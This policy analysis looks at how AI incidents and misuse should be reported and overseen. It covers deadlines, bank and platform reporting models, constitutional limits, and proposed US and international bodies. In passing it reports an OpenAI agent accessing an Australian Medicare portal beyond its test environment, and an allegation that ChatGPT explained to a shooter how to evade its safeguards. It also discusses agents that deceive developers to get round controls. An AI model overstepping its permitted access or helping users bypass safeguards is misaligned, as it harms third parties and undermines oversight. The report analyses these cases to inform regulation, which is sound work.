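On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was one of several incidents in which companies' models reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. As with Hugging Face, this wasn't misuse and OpenAI held the evidence itself, so the case is a fairly easy test of the reporting rules.

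Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the access. If it learned on 1 August, 44 of the 84 days had already passed, and if it learned on 31 August, 74 had. The deadlines above all start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so none of them would have shortened that part of the delay.

The rules could only have shortened the remaining 10 to 40 days. If the incident had been reportable, the deadlines would have been as follows:

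| Deadline | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 4 August | 3 September |
| 5 days (EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach) | 6 August | 5 September |
| 15 days (California) | 16 August | 15 September |

So with a late August discovery, even a fully applicable California law would have allowed OpenAI to wait five days longer than it did.

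It probably didn't apply, though. Only California's law was in force, out of the three state laws. Unless the access led to death, injury or damage on an enormous scale, the incident could qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls and thereby shown a greater catastrophic risk. An agent can find a gap in its test environment without deceiving anyone. New York and Illinois would have set a shorter deadline, but their laws probably wouldn't have helped even if they had started a year earlier, because New York's definition of an incident is the same as California's and Illinois's is very close to it.

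The EU's rules are the most likely to apply, because their threshold is lower and the Code mentions cyberattacks. But they exist to protect people in the EU, and it is doubtful that they cover an intrusion into an Australian system during a company's own testing. Britain's amendments might cover a similar intrusion into a British health service, but they had only been announced, a month after Australia found out. The Accord was also signed too late, and none of its four layers involves telling the victim.

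The American laws also don't require states to warn foreign governments. Even if OpenAI had owed California a report, the company would have sent it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That office may forward reports only to bodies listed in the law, which don't include foreign governments. New York's broader wording might allow its office to warn Australia. The European reports go to the AI Office and national authorities inside the EU.

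Based on what is publicly known, none of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. A rule requiring this would have to cover unauthorised access to someone else's system, regardless of damage, and make the company notify the system's owner. With a 72-hour deadline, Australia would have heard 7 to 37 days earlier and might have been able to check the portal's records while they were still recent.

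It would still not have heard until at least 47 days after the agent got in. Swaelens cited the Medicare case to argue that mandatory reporting needs to come with proper oversight of agents while they are running. A company that checks its agents' activity once a quarter can meet a 72-hour reporting deadline and still report an incident up to three months after it happened.

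## The arguments over who should be responsible

A reporting deadline sets when a company must report, but not who should look for misuse, pay for that work, act on a finding, or answer for a failure. These four responsibilities can fall on different parties, though people often argue about them as if they were one job.

### A warning that stayed inside OpenAI

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had spent several days describing gun violence. Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says about a dozen employees examined the messages and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided the messages didn't show "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company banned the account and told nobody. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler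 Ridge, including five students at the secondary school, then killed herself.

OpenAI had paid for the software and staff that detected the warning signs. It could act only by closing the user's account, and she had a second one that OpenAI found later. The police could have visited her home, but they didn't know about the chats. They had visited several times before over her mental health, and had once temporarily removed firearms. Nobody can say whether a report from OpenAI would have stopped her, but it would have let the police consider the chats alongside what they already knew about her.

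Courts will have to decide who is responsible. The parents of a wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, according to Associated Press (2026), and British Columbia sued in September. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, Lee, a lawyer, says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 earlier lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms that chatbot users suffered or caused.

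OpenAI may be responsible for more than its silence. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) relays a magazine's allegation that ChatGPT told the attacker how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and how to get around its safeguards.

OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for calling the police. According to Global News, a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it would refer the same account to the police if it were discovered today. The change may be an improvement, but OpenAI alone decided when to report a private conversation to the police.

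CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, objects that companies make such decisions without public accountability or enforceable consequences. The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants national rules with clear reporting thresholds. Michael Geist, a law professor quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, thinks OpenAI's original high threshold "sounds quite reasonable", but he too wants companies to be more open about their standards.

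Bruno (2026) warns in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a threshold low enough to require reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and its developer refers one in 10,000 of them to the police each year. At two hours each, those 50,000 reports would occupy about 55 full-time officers. Referring one user in 100 would occupy about 5,500.

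### The case for companies

The White House prefers to leave most of the work to companies. After tech firms signed the Accord, President Trump said that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department and the FBI supply regulation "automatically" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

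Under this arrangement, companies detect misuse, pay for the detection and act first, and the state prosecutes criminals afterwards. It's much less clear who is accountable if a company misses something, since the Accord has no penalties. Trump also has reasons to go easy on the companies. He promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology, and he wants them to keep building data centres in the United States. But his administration hasn't always trusted companies to police themselves, as its shutdown of Fable 5 showed.

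Some argue that companies should be responsible because a developer receives the prompts on its own service and no police force does. This access is important, but it supports giving the job to whoever holds the traffic, which is sometimes a cloud host. It doesn't support giving the job to anyone when an open-weight model runs on private hardware.

Companies can also act immediately. A classifier can block an answer before the user reads it, while a police officer might need days to get a warrant. But a company can't search a house or arrest anyone, and a banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently did. Companies' speed is a good reason to let them block answers and ban users, but not to let them decide whether to tell the police.

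Because OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT, it also seems fair that its customers and investors, rather than taxpayers, should pay to limit the harm ChatGPT does. That doesn't mean OpenAI should decide how much to spend. Suppose spending another $10 million a year on monitoring would prevent $30 million of harm, of which OpenAI would bear $5 million through lawsuits and lost customers. If the company counted only its own costs, it would refuse, even though the spending would leave society as a whole $20 million better off.

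The same conflict of interest affects what companies disclose. CSET, a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University, warns that companies may hesitate to report harm because of their reputations, and may hide advanced capabilities from competitors. It also says that a company that has promised not to release a model above some level of danger may release it anyway because it expects a competitor to offer something similar.

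Competition can weaken monitoring in much the same way. A business that doesn't want strangers reading its prompts can switch to a developer that keeps fewer logs, so the more careful developer loses the customer and the prompts go unread anyway. Requiring every developer to keep similar logs would reduce this problem, although some customers would still leave for open-weight models.

CSET criticizes voluntary promises, but in its post, which predates the Accord, it recommends building on companies' voluntary frameworks and says comprehensive legislation may be years away. It wants companies to publish enough evidence for outsiders to check whether they keep their promises, with legislation if they won't. It would also give employees a secure way to tell a government body when a company's actions don't match its commitments. CSET doesn't sell models, but it has some stake in the debate. It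 started with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and much of its work is advising governments.

Companies also lack secret intelligence about which people and weapons to look for. The nuclear classifier is some evidence that governments should respond by helping companies rather than replacing them. CSET points out that developers can share information with intelligence agencies too, since they see attacks that the agencies don't.

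### The case for the state

OpenAI itself makes much of the case for government responsibility. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that representative government, "not private companies acting alone", should decide how society manages the most serious risks. It argues that no company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing.

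The state's investigative powers matter as much as its knowledge. Police with the right legal orders can get records from every developer whose model a hacking group has used, and combine them with bank and phone data. They can also arrest people, while developers can only ban their accounts.

A government's authority to decide when an AI company should call the police about a user comes from voters. ChatGPT's users didn't choose the people who make that decision at OpenAI and can't remove them.

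OpenAI stands to benefit from the kind of government oversight it proposes. Its plan would have Congress set rules that override state laws on the same risks, which would spare the company from following several sets of rules. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, so developers, including OpenAI, would still decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. However, the plan also calls for yearly audits and enforceable consequences, and it rejects blanket protection from liability, which might have helped OpenAI in its current lawsuits.

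Whether a government could do more than this depends partly on its staff. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that only the federal government can comprehensively assess AI systems for abilities that matter to national security, although one might expect the institute, a think tank allied with Trump, to favour leaving things to business. But the paper calls the government "structurally unable" to meet its needs in AI. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, while the institute puts median pay for software engineers in the industry above $500,000, and experts who join the government may have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

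This objection applies more strongly to a government detector than to a government rule. A detector that covered the large chatbots would need engineers to maintain it every day and analysts to read what it flagged. A rule that set a threshold for police referrals would need a small group of experts to write it and occasionally revise it.

Political interference is harder to fix with money. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the administration has forced out nearly all senior career officials at CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and removed leaders at the NSA for political reasons. It also cites reports that David Sacks, after leaving his White House job, got Trump to delay the executive order in May, then dropped his opposition once officials shortened the government's testing period. Some developers made large donations to Trump or his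 projects while lobbying for exemptions.

The Brennan Center is a liberal law institute and often opposes this administration. But it objects to officials who answer only to the president, and it wants Congress to set standards and perhaps fund an independent authority. The danger it describes would be greater if the government also had access to users' conversations. An official who disliked one developer could look harder for misuse of its models than of a competitor's, and publish accurate but lopsided results.

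Voters can punish a government that neglects AI misuse, but elections are slow and don't let them give detailed instructions. Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for much stricter AI rules, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But by his own account, AI was only about the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the result of November's elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress and would still need Republican votes to reach the 67 senators and 290 representatives required to override a veto.

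The surveillance objection is the most serious, because a more competent government would make the problem worse. Canada is considering a bill that would require electronic service providers to keep more metadata, such as records of who contacted whom, and give police and intelligence agents easier access to it. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that officials could sometimes demand information without a warrant. The government says it needs the powers to deal with crimes such as extortion over WhatsApp. Matt Hatfield of OpenMedia, a civil society group, objects to a "filing cabinet" of data about millions of people who are not suspected of a crime.

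A government archive of chatbot conversations would reveal much more about people than phone metadata does. Metadata may show that someone phoned a clinic, while a conversation can include the symptoms, the family argument about them and a draft of a resignation letter. Governments also misuse AI themselves, and a detector run by China or Mali would have been very unlikely to report the surveillance projects that Anthropic caught.

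### What sharing does to detection

If neither side can do everything, sharing looks like the obvious answer. It can also give each side an excuse to relax.

Suppose a developer and a government institute both look for weaknesses in the same model's safeguards, and each would find 60% of them if it were the only tester. If their successes are independent, together they find 84%, because both miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But if each puts in less effort because the other is checking too, and finds only 35%, together they find about 58%, slightly less than one careful tester would. The figure could be lower still, because testers with similar training tend to look in the same places.

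OpenAI's proposal has a version of this risk. If CAISI missed its deadline and the developer released the model anyway, the public might assume the government had checked it, while CAISI could point out that the release was the developer's decision.

When customers misuse a model, the company and the state mostly act one after the other. Suppose a company detects 60% of dangerous users and refers half of those to the police, who properly follow up 20% of referrals. The state then acts on 6% of dangerous users (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2). Raising the company's detection rate to 90% would increase that share to only 9%, while raising the police follow-up rate to 60% instead would increase it to 18%.

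A better classifier does little good if nobody acts on its findings. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the process failed at the referral. Dividing the work between governments and companies seems sensible when each has a different job and someone can check whether it was done, as with the nuclear classifier. It is riskier when both are vaguely responsible for "safety".

### Banks and platforms

American law already requires some private companies to report on their customers. Banks must report possible money laundering and other crimes, and online platforms must report child sexual abuse material.

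| | Banks | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Who must search | Banks must monitor for suspicious activity | Nobody, though most large platforms choose to |
| Who must report | The bank, usually within 30 days of detection | The platform, as soon as reasonably possible once it knows |
| Who receives the report | FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to police |
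| Reports | About 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 | 36.2 million in 2023; 20.5 million in 2024 |
| Who pays | Banks for the search; taxpayers for FinCEN and police | Platforms for the search; largely federal grants for NCMEC; taxpayers for police |
| Penalty for not reporting | Can reach billions of dollars | Up to $1 million for a repeat failure by a very large platform |

Banks have to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and they can't tell the customer. The law protects a bank from being sued for filing a report but can punish it severely for failing to file one, so a sensible bank reports when in doubt. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures that included not monitoring most of its transactions.

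In 2017, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, according to a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The banks spent $2.4 billion, or roughly $3,750 per report, though that money also covered related work such as sanctions checks.

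The institute wants lighter rules, so it has a reason to publicise a low figure. The figure also understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database years later without contacting the bank. Still, a system that punishes only missing reports will produce many weak ones, and an AI company facing billion-dollar fines would probably behave as banks do.

Misuse is harder to detect when someone spreads it over several companies. AI developers still have this problem, but banks have ways to reduce it. FinCEN regularly sends banks the names of people under investigation, and the banks check whether they have accounts for them. Banks are also legally protected when they share suspicions about money laundering with each other. These measures make it a little easier to catch a customer who spreads suspicious payments over three banks.

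Platforms have a narrower duty. They have to report apparent abuse material they know about, but the law explicitly exempts them from having to look for it. Most large platforms look anyway, mainly by comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known images. This method is cheap to run and rarely flags an innocent picture.

Even so, the number of reports is overwhelming. NCMEC classed about 64,000 of the 2023 reports as urgent, or one in 570. In 2024, researchers at Stanford found that police often couldn't tell which reports to investigate first, partly because platforms left out important details. The drop in reports in 2024 doesn't necessarily mean there was less abuse, because platforms had begun to combine reports about the same viral image and more of their users' messages were encrypted.

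Errors become more likely when software judges new material instead of matching it to known images. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google's software had flagged photographs a father took of his small son for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. He had no public official to appeal to, because the ban was Google's private decision.

Monitoring AI conversations is closer to the banks' case than to fingerprint matching. A platform has no list of known requests for help with a pathogen to compare with each new prompt. If AI companies had to report everything suspicious, they would have the same incentive to over-report as banks, with much less reliable detection. If they had to report only serious cases that an employee had read, they would file fewer and better reports, but would miss the conversations that the employee misjudged.

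### Private searches and compelled ones

The law treats banks and platforms differently partly because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons.

In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents didn't need a warrant to look at what the employees had already found. If the government had ordered the company to open packages, the employees would have been acting on its behalf, and the Fourth Amendment would have applied to them.

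A private company's search can count as a government search even without a direct government order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules only authorised the tests, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable for safety, so a compelled search can be legal, but the government has to justify it.

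That explains why the platform law requires reports but not searches. If Congress ordered platforms to scan every message, defendants could argue that the scan was a warrantless government search and ask courts to exclude the evidence. Some guilty people might then go free.

The government can require banks to monitor their customers because the Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the contents of emails are protected, and in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to extend *Miller* to long-term phone location records. A conversation with a chatbot looks more like an email than a bank statement, but whether it gets the same protection doesn't seem to be settled.

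OpenAI might flag a request for attack code from Colin, the intruder imagined earlier, under its own policy. If an employee reads the request and the company sends it to the police, the police can probably read the same text without a warrant. If a statute had required OpenAI to scan his prompts, his lawyer would have a serious argument for keeping them out of court. The scan could still have blocked the code, so legally required monitoring might prevent an attack but make the would-be attacker harder to prosecute.

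It may also matter whether an employee reads the conversation before the police do. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files to known abuse images, but nobody at Google had opened them. A federal appeals court decided that the police needed a warrant to open them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. The police learn less from a classifier's guess about a new conversation than from a match with a known image, so the argument for requiring a warrant seems stronger for conversations.

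Government help with a classifier is probably safe if the company has its own reasons to use the classifier and keeps control of it, as Anthropic did with the NNSA's indicators. The more an agency directs what a company looks for and whom it reports, the more the company resembles the government's agent. If a government detector received every prompt, that would plainly be a government search. California's approach is harder to classify, because a company chooses what monitoring to promise, but the state can then punish it for breaking the promise. A court might still call that monitoring private, since the company could have promised less.

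## Institutions proposed for the task

Most of the proposed institutions would leave the searching to developers, which avoids some of these constitutional problems. They differ in what developers would send them, what they could do with it, and whether anyone would have to cooperate.

None of the American bills described here seems to have passed either house of Congress by the start of December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors, several of whom belong to the incoming Democratic majority, can reintroduce them, but Crowell & Moring (2026) warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

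### Bigger and stronger testers

In June, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the American testing centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would give the centre $20 million a year in taxpayers' money. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted a higher figure but didn't want to endanger the bill. A statute would make the centre harder to close, but it apparently wouldn't force any company to hand over a model, and it wouldn't enable the centre to see what users are doing.

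OpenAI's blueprint goes further. It would make testing compulsory but give the centre no veto. The centre would get classified computing and help from the security agencies. It would also certify outside assessors to periodically examine developers' safeguards and internal monitoring. Their reviews might give the government an indirect view of how well a company watches for misuse.

Khan (2026), reviewing the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that a test with a deadline constrains developers only as far as the centre has the capacity to carry it out. If the law allows 30 days and the centre has enough staff to test two models at a time, it can do about 24 evaluations a year. If five developers each submit eight models in a year, at least 16 of the 40 will be released without a full evaluation. A developer with something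 to hide could submit its model in a busy month to improve its chances of avoiding one.

Khan also worries that Congress could override the state laws immediately, while the centre might need years to develop the tests meant to replace them. In the meantime, neither system would work properly. She suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently itself than by building up a private industry of assessors.

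Anthropic has proposed a system closer to aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. A bad result would then have real consequences, but a slow or mistaken evaluation would also harm the developer much more.

The American AI Security Act would give this work to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial changes, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities, and could extend the review by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

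Like OpenAI's plan, this bill would let a developer release a model if the government didn't finish testing it in time. But the NSA already has cleared staff and skilled hackers, so it would be less likely to run out of time on a cyber test. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack both the capacity and the clearances to replace it. The agency would probably need help with biology, and its own hacking would still give it a conflict of interest. Taxpayers would presumably pay, through a largely secret budget. The bill is before the House committees on Intelligence and on Energy and Commerce.

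The most ambitious of the testing proposals is "CAISI+", from the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It would test models, fund safety research and warn the president directly about AI emergencies. Its director could add assessments to the president's daily intelligence briefing and call urgent meetings of senior national security officials.

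CAISI+ would cost $67–155 million a year, a range that includes the Institute for Progress's $84 million estimate. Setting it up would cost another $155–275 million, or roughly 15 to 28 years of the present centre's appropriation. Much of the difficulty is in building a computing facility that can keep out the best foreign intelligence services. The facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips. But some tests require a copy of the model's weights, and a government building that held several companies' weights would be an attractive target for theft. The Federation says that without such a facility the centre couldn't safely hold the weights.

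The proposal doesn't give the centre any power over companies. Under the proposal, the White House would study whether the centre needs some, such as the subpoena power of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The centre could use a subpoena to get a developer's logs after an attack. The Federation wanted the centre fully running by early 2027, which would have required work to start at once and continue for 18 months or more. With the budget still at $10 million, the centre can't meet that date.

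### A centre for exchanging secrets

These testers would learn much more about models than about their users. Hersman's proposed AI Threat Fusion Center would receive ongoing reports of misuse. Companies would send it suspicious patterns of behaviour, high-risk prompts and answers, and evidence of foreign groups misusing their models. Intelligence agencies would share what they know about how such groups work, and companies could use this to improve their classifiers. The centre would also run classified tests. Hersman would start with biology, because cyber threats already have better channels for sharing information.

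Participation in the centre would be voluntary. She hopes to attract companies by offering them protection from liability, relief from some export controls and a share in running it. Government and industry would split the costs, partly by lending the centre staff.

The legal relief is important because export-control law restricts the sharing of information that could help someone build a weapon. A developer that discovers such information in its model's answers may therefore find it safer to tell nobody. Competitors that pool information can also breach antitrust law. Hersman thinks a formal centre with clear rules would reduce both problems, although Congress might have to change the export rules.

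Security clearances would limit who could receive the information, because they take a long time to get and only US citizens are eligible, while frontier developers employ many foreigners. The centre would therefore rely on a small group of cleared people and on "tear lines", versions of secret reports with enough removed that people without clearances can read them. The nuclear indicators that the NNSA gave Anthropic were a similar compromise.

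The centre's protections could make it harder to catch people who misuse models. Companies wouldn't send it identifiable user logs, and it would stay separate from domestic law enforcement. These limits answer much of the surveillance objection and should make companies more willing to talk. But unless the rules let the centre tell a company to call the FBI, its analysts could conclude that a user was building a weapon and have no way to identify him or get him arrested.

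Hersman wanted officials to plan the centre as part of the security partnerships that the White House ordered in June. It is unclear whether any of those partnerships includes a similar centre.

### Bills that require reports

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create one federal office to receive incident reports, under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Frontier developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public could also file reports.

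*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that an earlier draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident in the new version don't require any harm. A developer would have to report stolen weights, for example, even if the thief hadn't yet used them. The fourth kind, misuse by customers, would count only after a catastrophic risk had materialised and caused harm, as in California, so a developer that stopped a would-be poisoner in time wouldn't have to report the attempt.

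The penalties are much heavier than California's. Each day of a violation carries a separate penalty of up to $1 million. A company that hid a reportable incident for 100 days could owe $100 million.

The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. These verifiers would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety plan was adequate. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a federal verifier could object that the plan itself was too weak. Developers would pay for the verifiers, who would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, which may be hard when their only possible clients are perhaps half a dozen AI companies.

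A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could ask for a quick hearing. This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. If this had been law in June, the administration would have had to state its grounds for shutting down Fable 5 instead of sending a letter without details.

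Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties in the areas it covers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. The full text hadn't appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would also broaden incident reporting, which would fix the bill's biggest gap if it covers serious attempts at misuse.

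A smaller bill might pass more easily. A Republican introduced a stand-alone bill on 25 June, and it was still in committee in July (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran thinks separating incident reporting from the larger disputes could win more support from both parties, according to PYMNTS.

Moran is also behind the AI Kill Switch Act, with the Democrat Ted Lieu. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system. It could fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says that Lieu wanted to pass it before January, but in late November it was still in committee. A shutdown order makes some sense for a model that is out of control,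 but it is a poor response to one dangerous customer because it cuts off everyone else too.

A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would use the Pentagon's buying power to make AI companies report problems. Companies with defence AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report incidents such as stolen model weights within 72 hours. They would have to report serious weaknesses or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of realising the problem was serious. They would also have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

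These reports would continue while the models were in use, which is an improvement on a single test before release. But they would mostly cover the contractor's own security and the model's behaviour. The Pentagon would learn that users had got past a safeguard, but not necessarily who they were or what they wanted. The bill might also not cover Anthropic, since the Pentagon left the company out of its May agreements. The contractors would pay for the reporting and could presumably add the cost to their prices.

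### Evaluators on the inside and victims on the outside

The yearly audits under Illinois law and the Accord will take place after the fact. In September Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this on its own. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge.

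An evaluator who sits near a company's investigations team could notice that nobody had looked at a flagged account for a month, which none of the proposed government testers would see. But the company would decide by contract what the evaluator could read, and whether the evaluator could publish anything or contact the authorities. If the company can also end the contract at will, a blunt evaluator will lose the job sooner than a tactful one. A law could set minimum terms for the contract, as the FRONTIER Act does for auditors by forbidding payments that depend on the result. Even then, evaluators at OpenAI wouldn't see what an OpenAI user was also asking Claude.

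The administration's planned information-sharing centre for banks, utilities and similar firms would rely on reports from victims of attacks. Many industries already have similar centres, often funded by members' fees. A warning is useful even if nobody knows which model the attacker used, so the centre could also help against attacks that use open-weight models.

But its members can't see prompts, and they may prefer not to admit that someone broke in. Requiring them to report break-ins wouldn't be simple. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, officials still haven't decided which incidents it covers. It is unclear whether the planned centre has begun work.

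### International bodies

The national AI institutes, each funded by its own government, have had a network since 2024. Through it they can compare testing methods and share some results. The network has no power over companies or its members, and it can share only what those members have. Hersman thinks a network is more realistic than a joint international centre because a centre would take too long to negotiate. She also says the United States and Britain know far more about these dangers than most other countries, and that limits on foreign access to frontier models will widen the gap.

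Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, with further talks due by November. It is unclear whether those talks took place or what counts as an incident. The channel could help if a criminal in one country used a model from the other, or if one government needed to explain that an attack by a runaway AI agent wasn't deliberate. It would be much less useful if one of the governments were behind the misuse.

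Some researchers want an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how one might develop. National institutes would first test models together and then agree on safeguards. Later, an agency would check that countries followed them, and eventually it would inspect data centres. Countries without certified rules for frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips, which would give governments a strong reason to join.

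Belfield chose the nuclear comparison because training frontier models needs huge, visible facilities and chips that very few companies can make. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. He concedes that the idea would be much weaker if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

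A larger problem is that such an agency would look for secret training, and misuse needs far fewer chips. Under one proposed method, inspectors would send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that a chip is doing work its owner hasn't declared. Inspectors would learn nothing about the content of the work, which is good for privacy, but a data centre could pass every inspection while a customer used a declared model to plan an attack. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades. Member states would presumably pay, as they do for the nuclear agency.

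### How the designs compare

The times in the table are rough estimates, except where a proposal gives its own.

| Design | Sight of real use | Security clearance | Legal power | Independence | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American testing centre in statute | None in the House bill; some through assessors in OpenAI's plan | Limited now; more in OpenAI's plan | None in the House bill; compulsory tests but no veto in OpenAI's | Answers to the commerce secretary | Exists; years to reach OpenAI's version |
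| NSA review | None after release | Yes | Access, and some power over release | From companies, but not from the government's own hacking | Months, for the rules |
| CAISI+ | None without subpoenas | Yes | Still to be studied | Answers to the administration | 18 months or more |
| Fusion centre | Selected prompts and patterns, without names | Yes, for a small group | None | Companies and government run it together | Perhaps a year |
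| FRONTIER Act | Incidents with harm; verifiers can see records | Not its purpose | Reports, audits, fines and emergency orders | Licensed verifiers, paid by developers | 180 days for reporting; over a year for verifiers |
| Defence contractors' reports | Some evasions of safeguards | Yes, at the Pentagon | Reports from large contractors | The Pentagon is also the customer | 180 days, for the rules |
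| Infrastructure centre | Attacks, but no prompts | For some members | None | Members may hide embarrassing break-ins | Perhaps a year |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the best, at one company | Only if the government clears them | Whatever the contract says | Weak if the company can dismiss them | Weeks or months |
| Network of institutes | None | Varies by country | None | Varies by country | Exists |
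| US–China channel | Only what a government chooses to share | Officials only | None | None from either government | Announced in September |
| International agency | Computing use, but no content | Limited | Inspections, backed by chip controls | From companies, though large states would have influence | Years or decades |

Of the proposed institutions, the one that could best observe users is the weakest legally. Those with the strongest powers would use them mostly on models rather than on users, even though a person may need only an account to misuse a model.

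### A suspected biological weapons project

Suppose an American developer's classifier flags three accounts over two months. One user asks how to grow a dangerous virus in quantity, another how to keep it stable, and the third how to buy laboratory equipment without attracting attention. An analyst notices that all three accounts belong to the same small company, which seems to be a front for a foreign military institute. The work could be a weapons project, or a vaccine programme whose managers are secretive about purchases.

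The developer can block the answers immediately, but it can't decide well on its own whether to close the accounts. Closing them would tell the users that somebody had noticed. An intelligence agency might prefer to leave the accounts open and watch, and it might already know what the institute does.

Today the developer has no obvious agency to call, because there is no established channel for reporting biological threats. California doesn't require a report, because nobody has been harmed. The developer would probably call the FBI, or whoever it knows at CAISSI or the NSA. If the developer is Anthropic, its June promise to report malicious activity might apply. CAISSI's scientists might be able to judge how dangerous the answers were, but they don't investigate people. The FBI does, but the institute is abroad. Meanwhile, the company's lawyers might spend several days deciding whether export-control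 law lets them send the conversations to anyone.

A CAISSI established by statute would at least be a permanent office to call, and OpenAI's version would have better access to biological weapons experts. If the NSA had reviewed the model before release, it might already know how much the model could help with such a project, and might have insisted on stronger safeguards. Neither CAISSI nor the NSA would automatically hear about the three accounts. CAISI+ could tell the president within a day. With subpoena power, it could also ask other developers whether the same institute had accounts with them.

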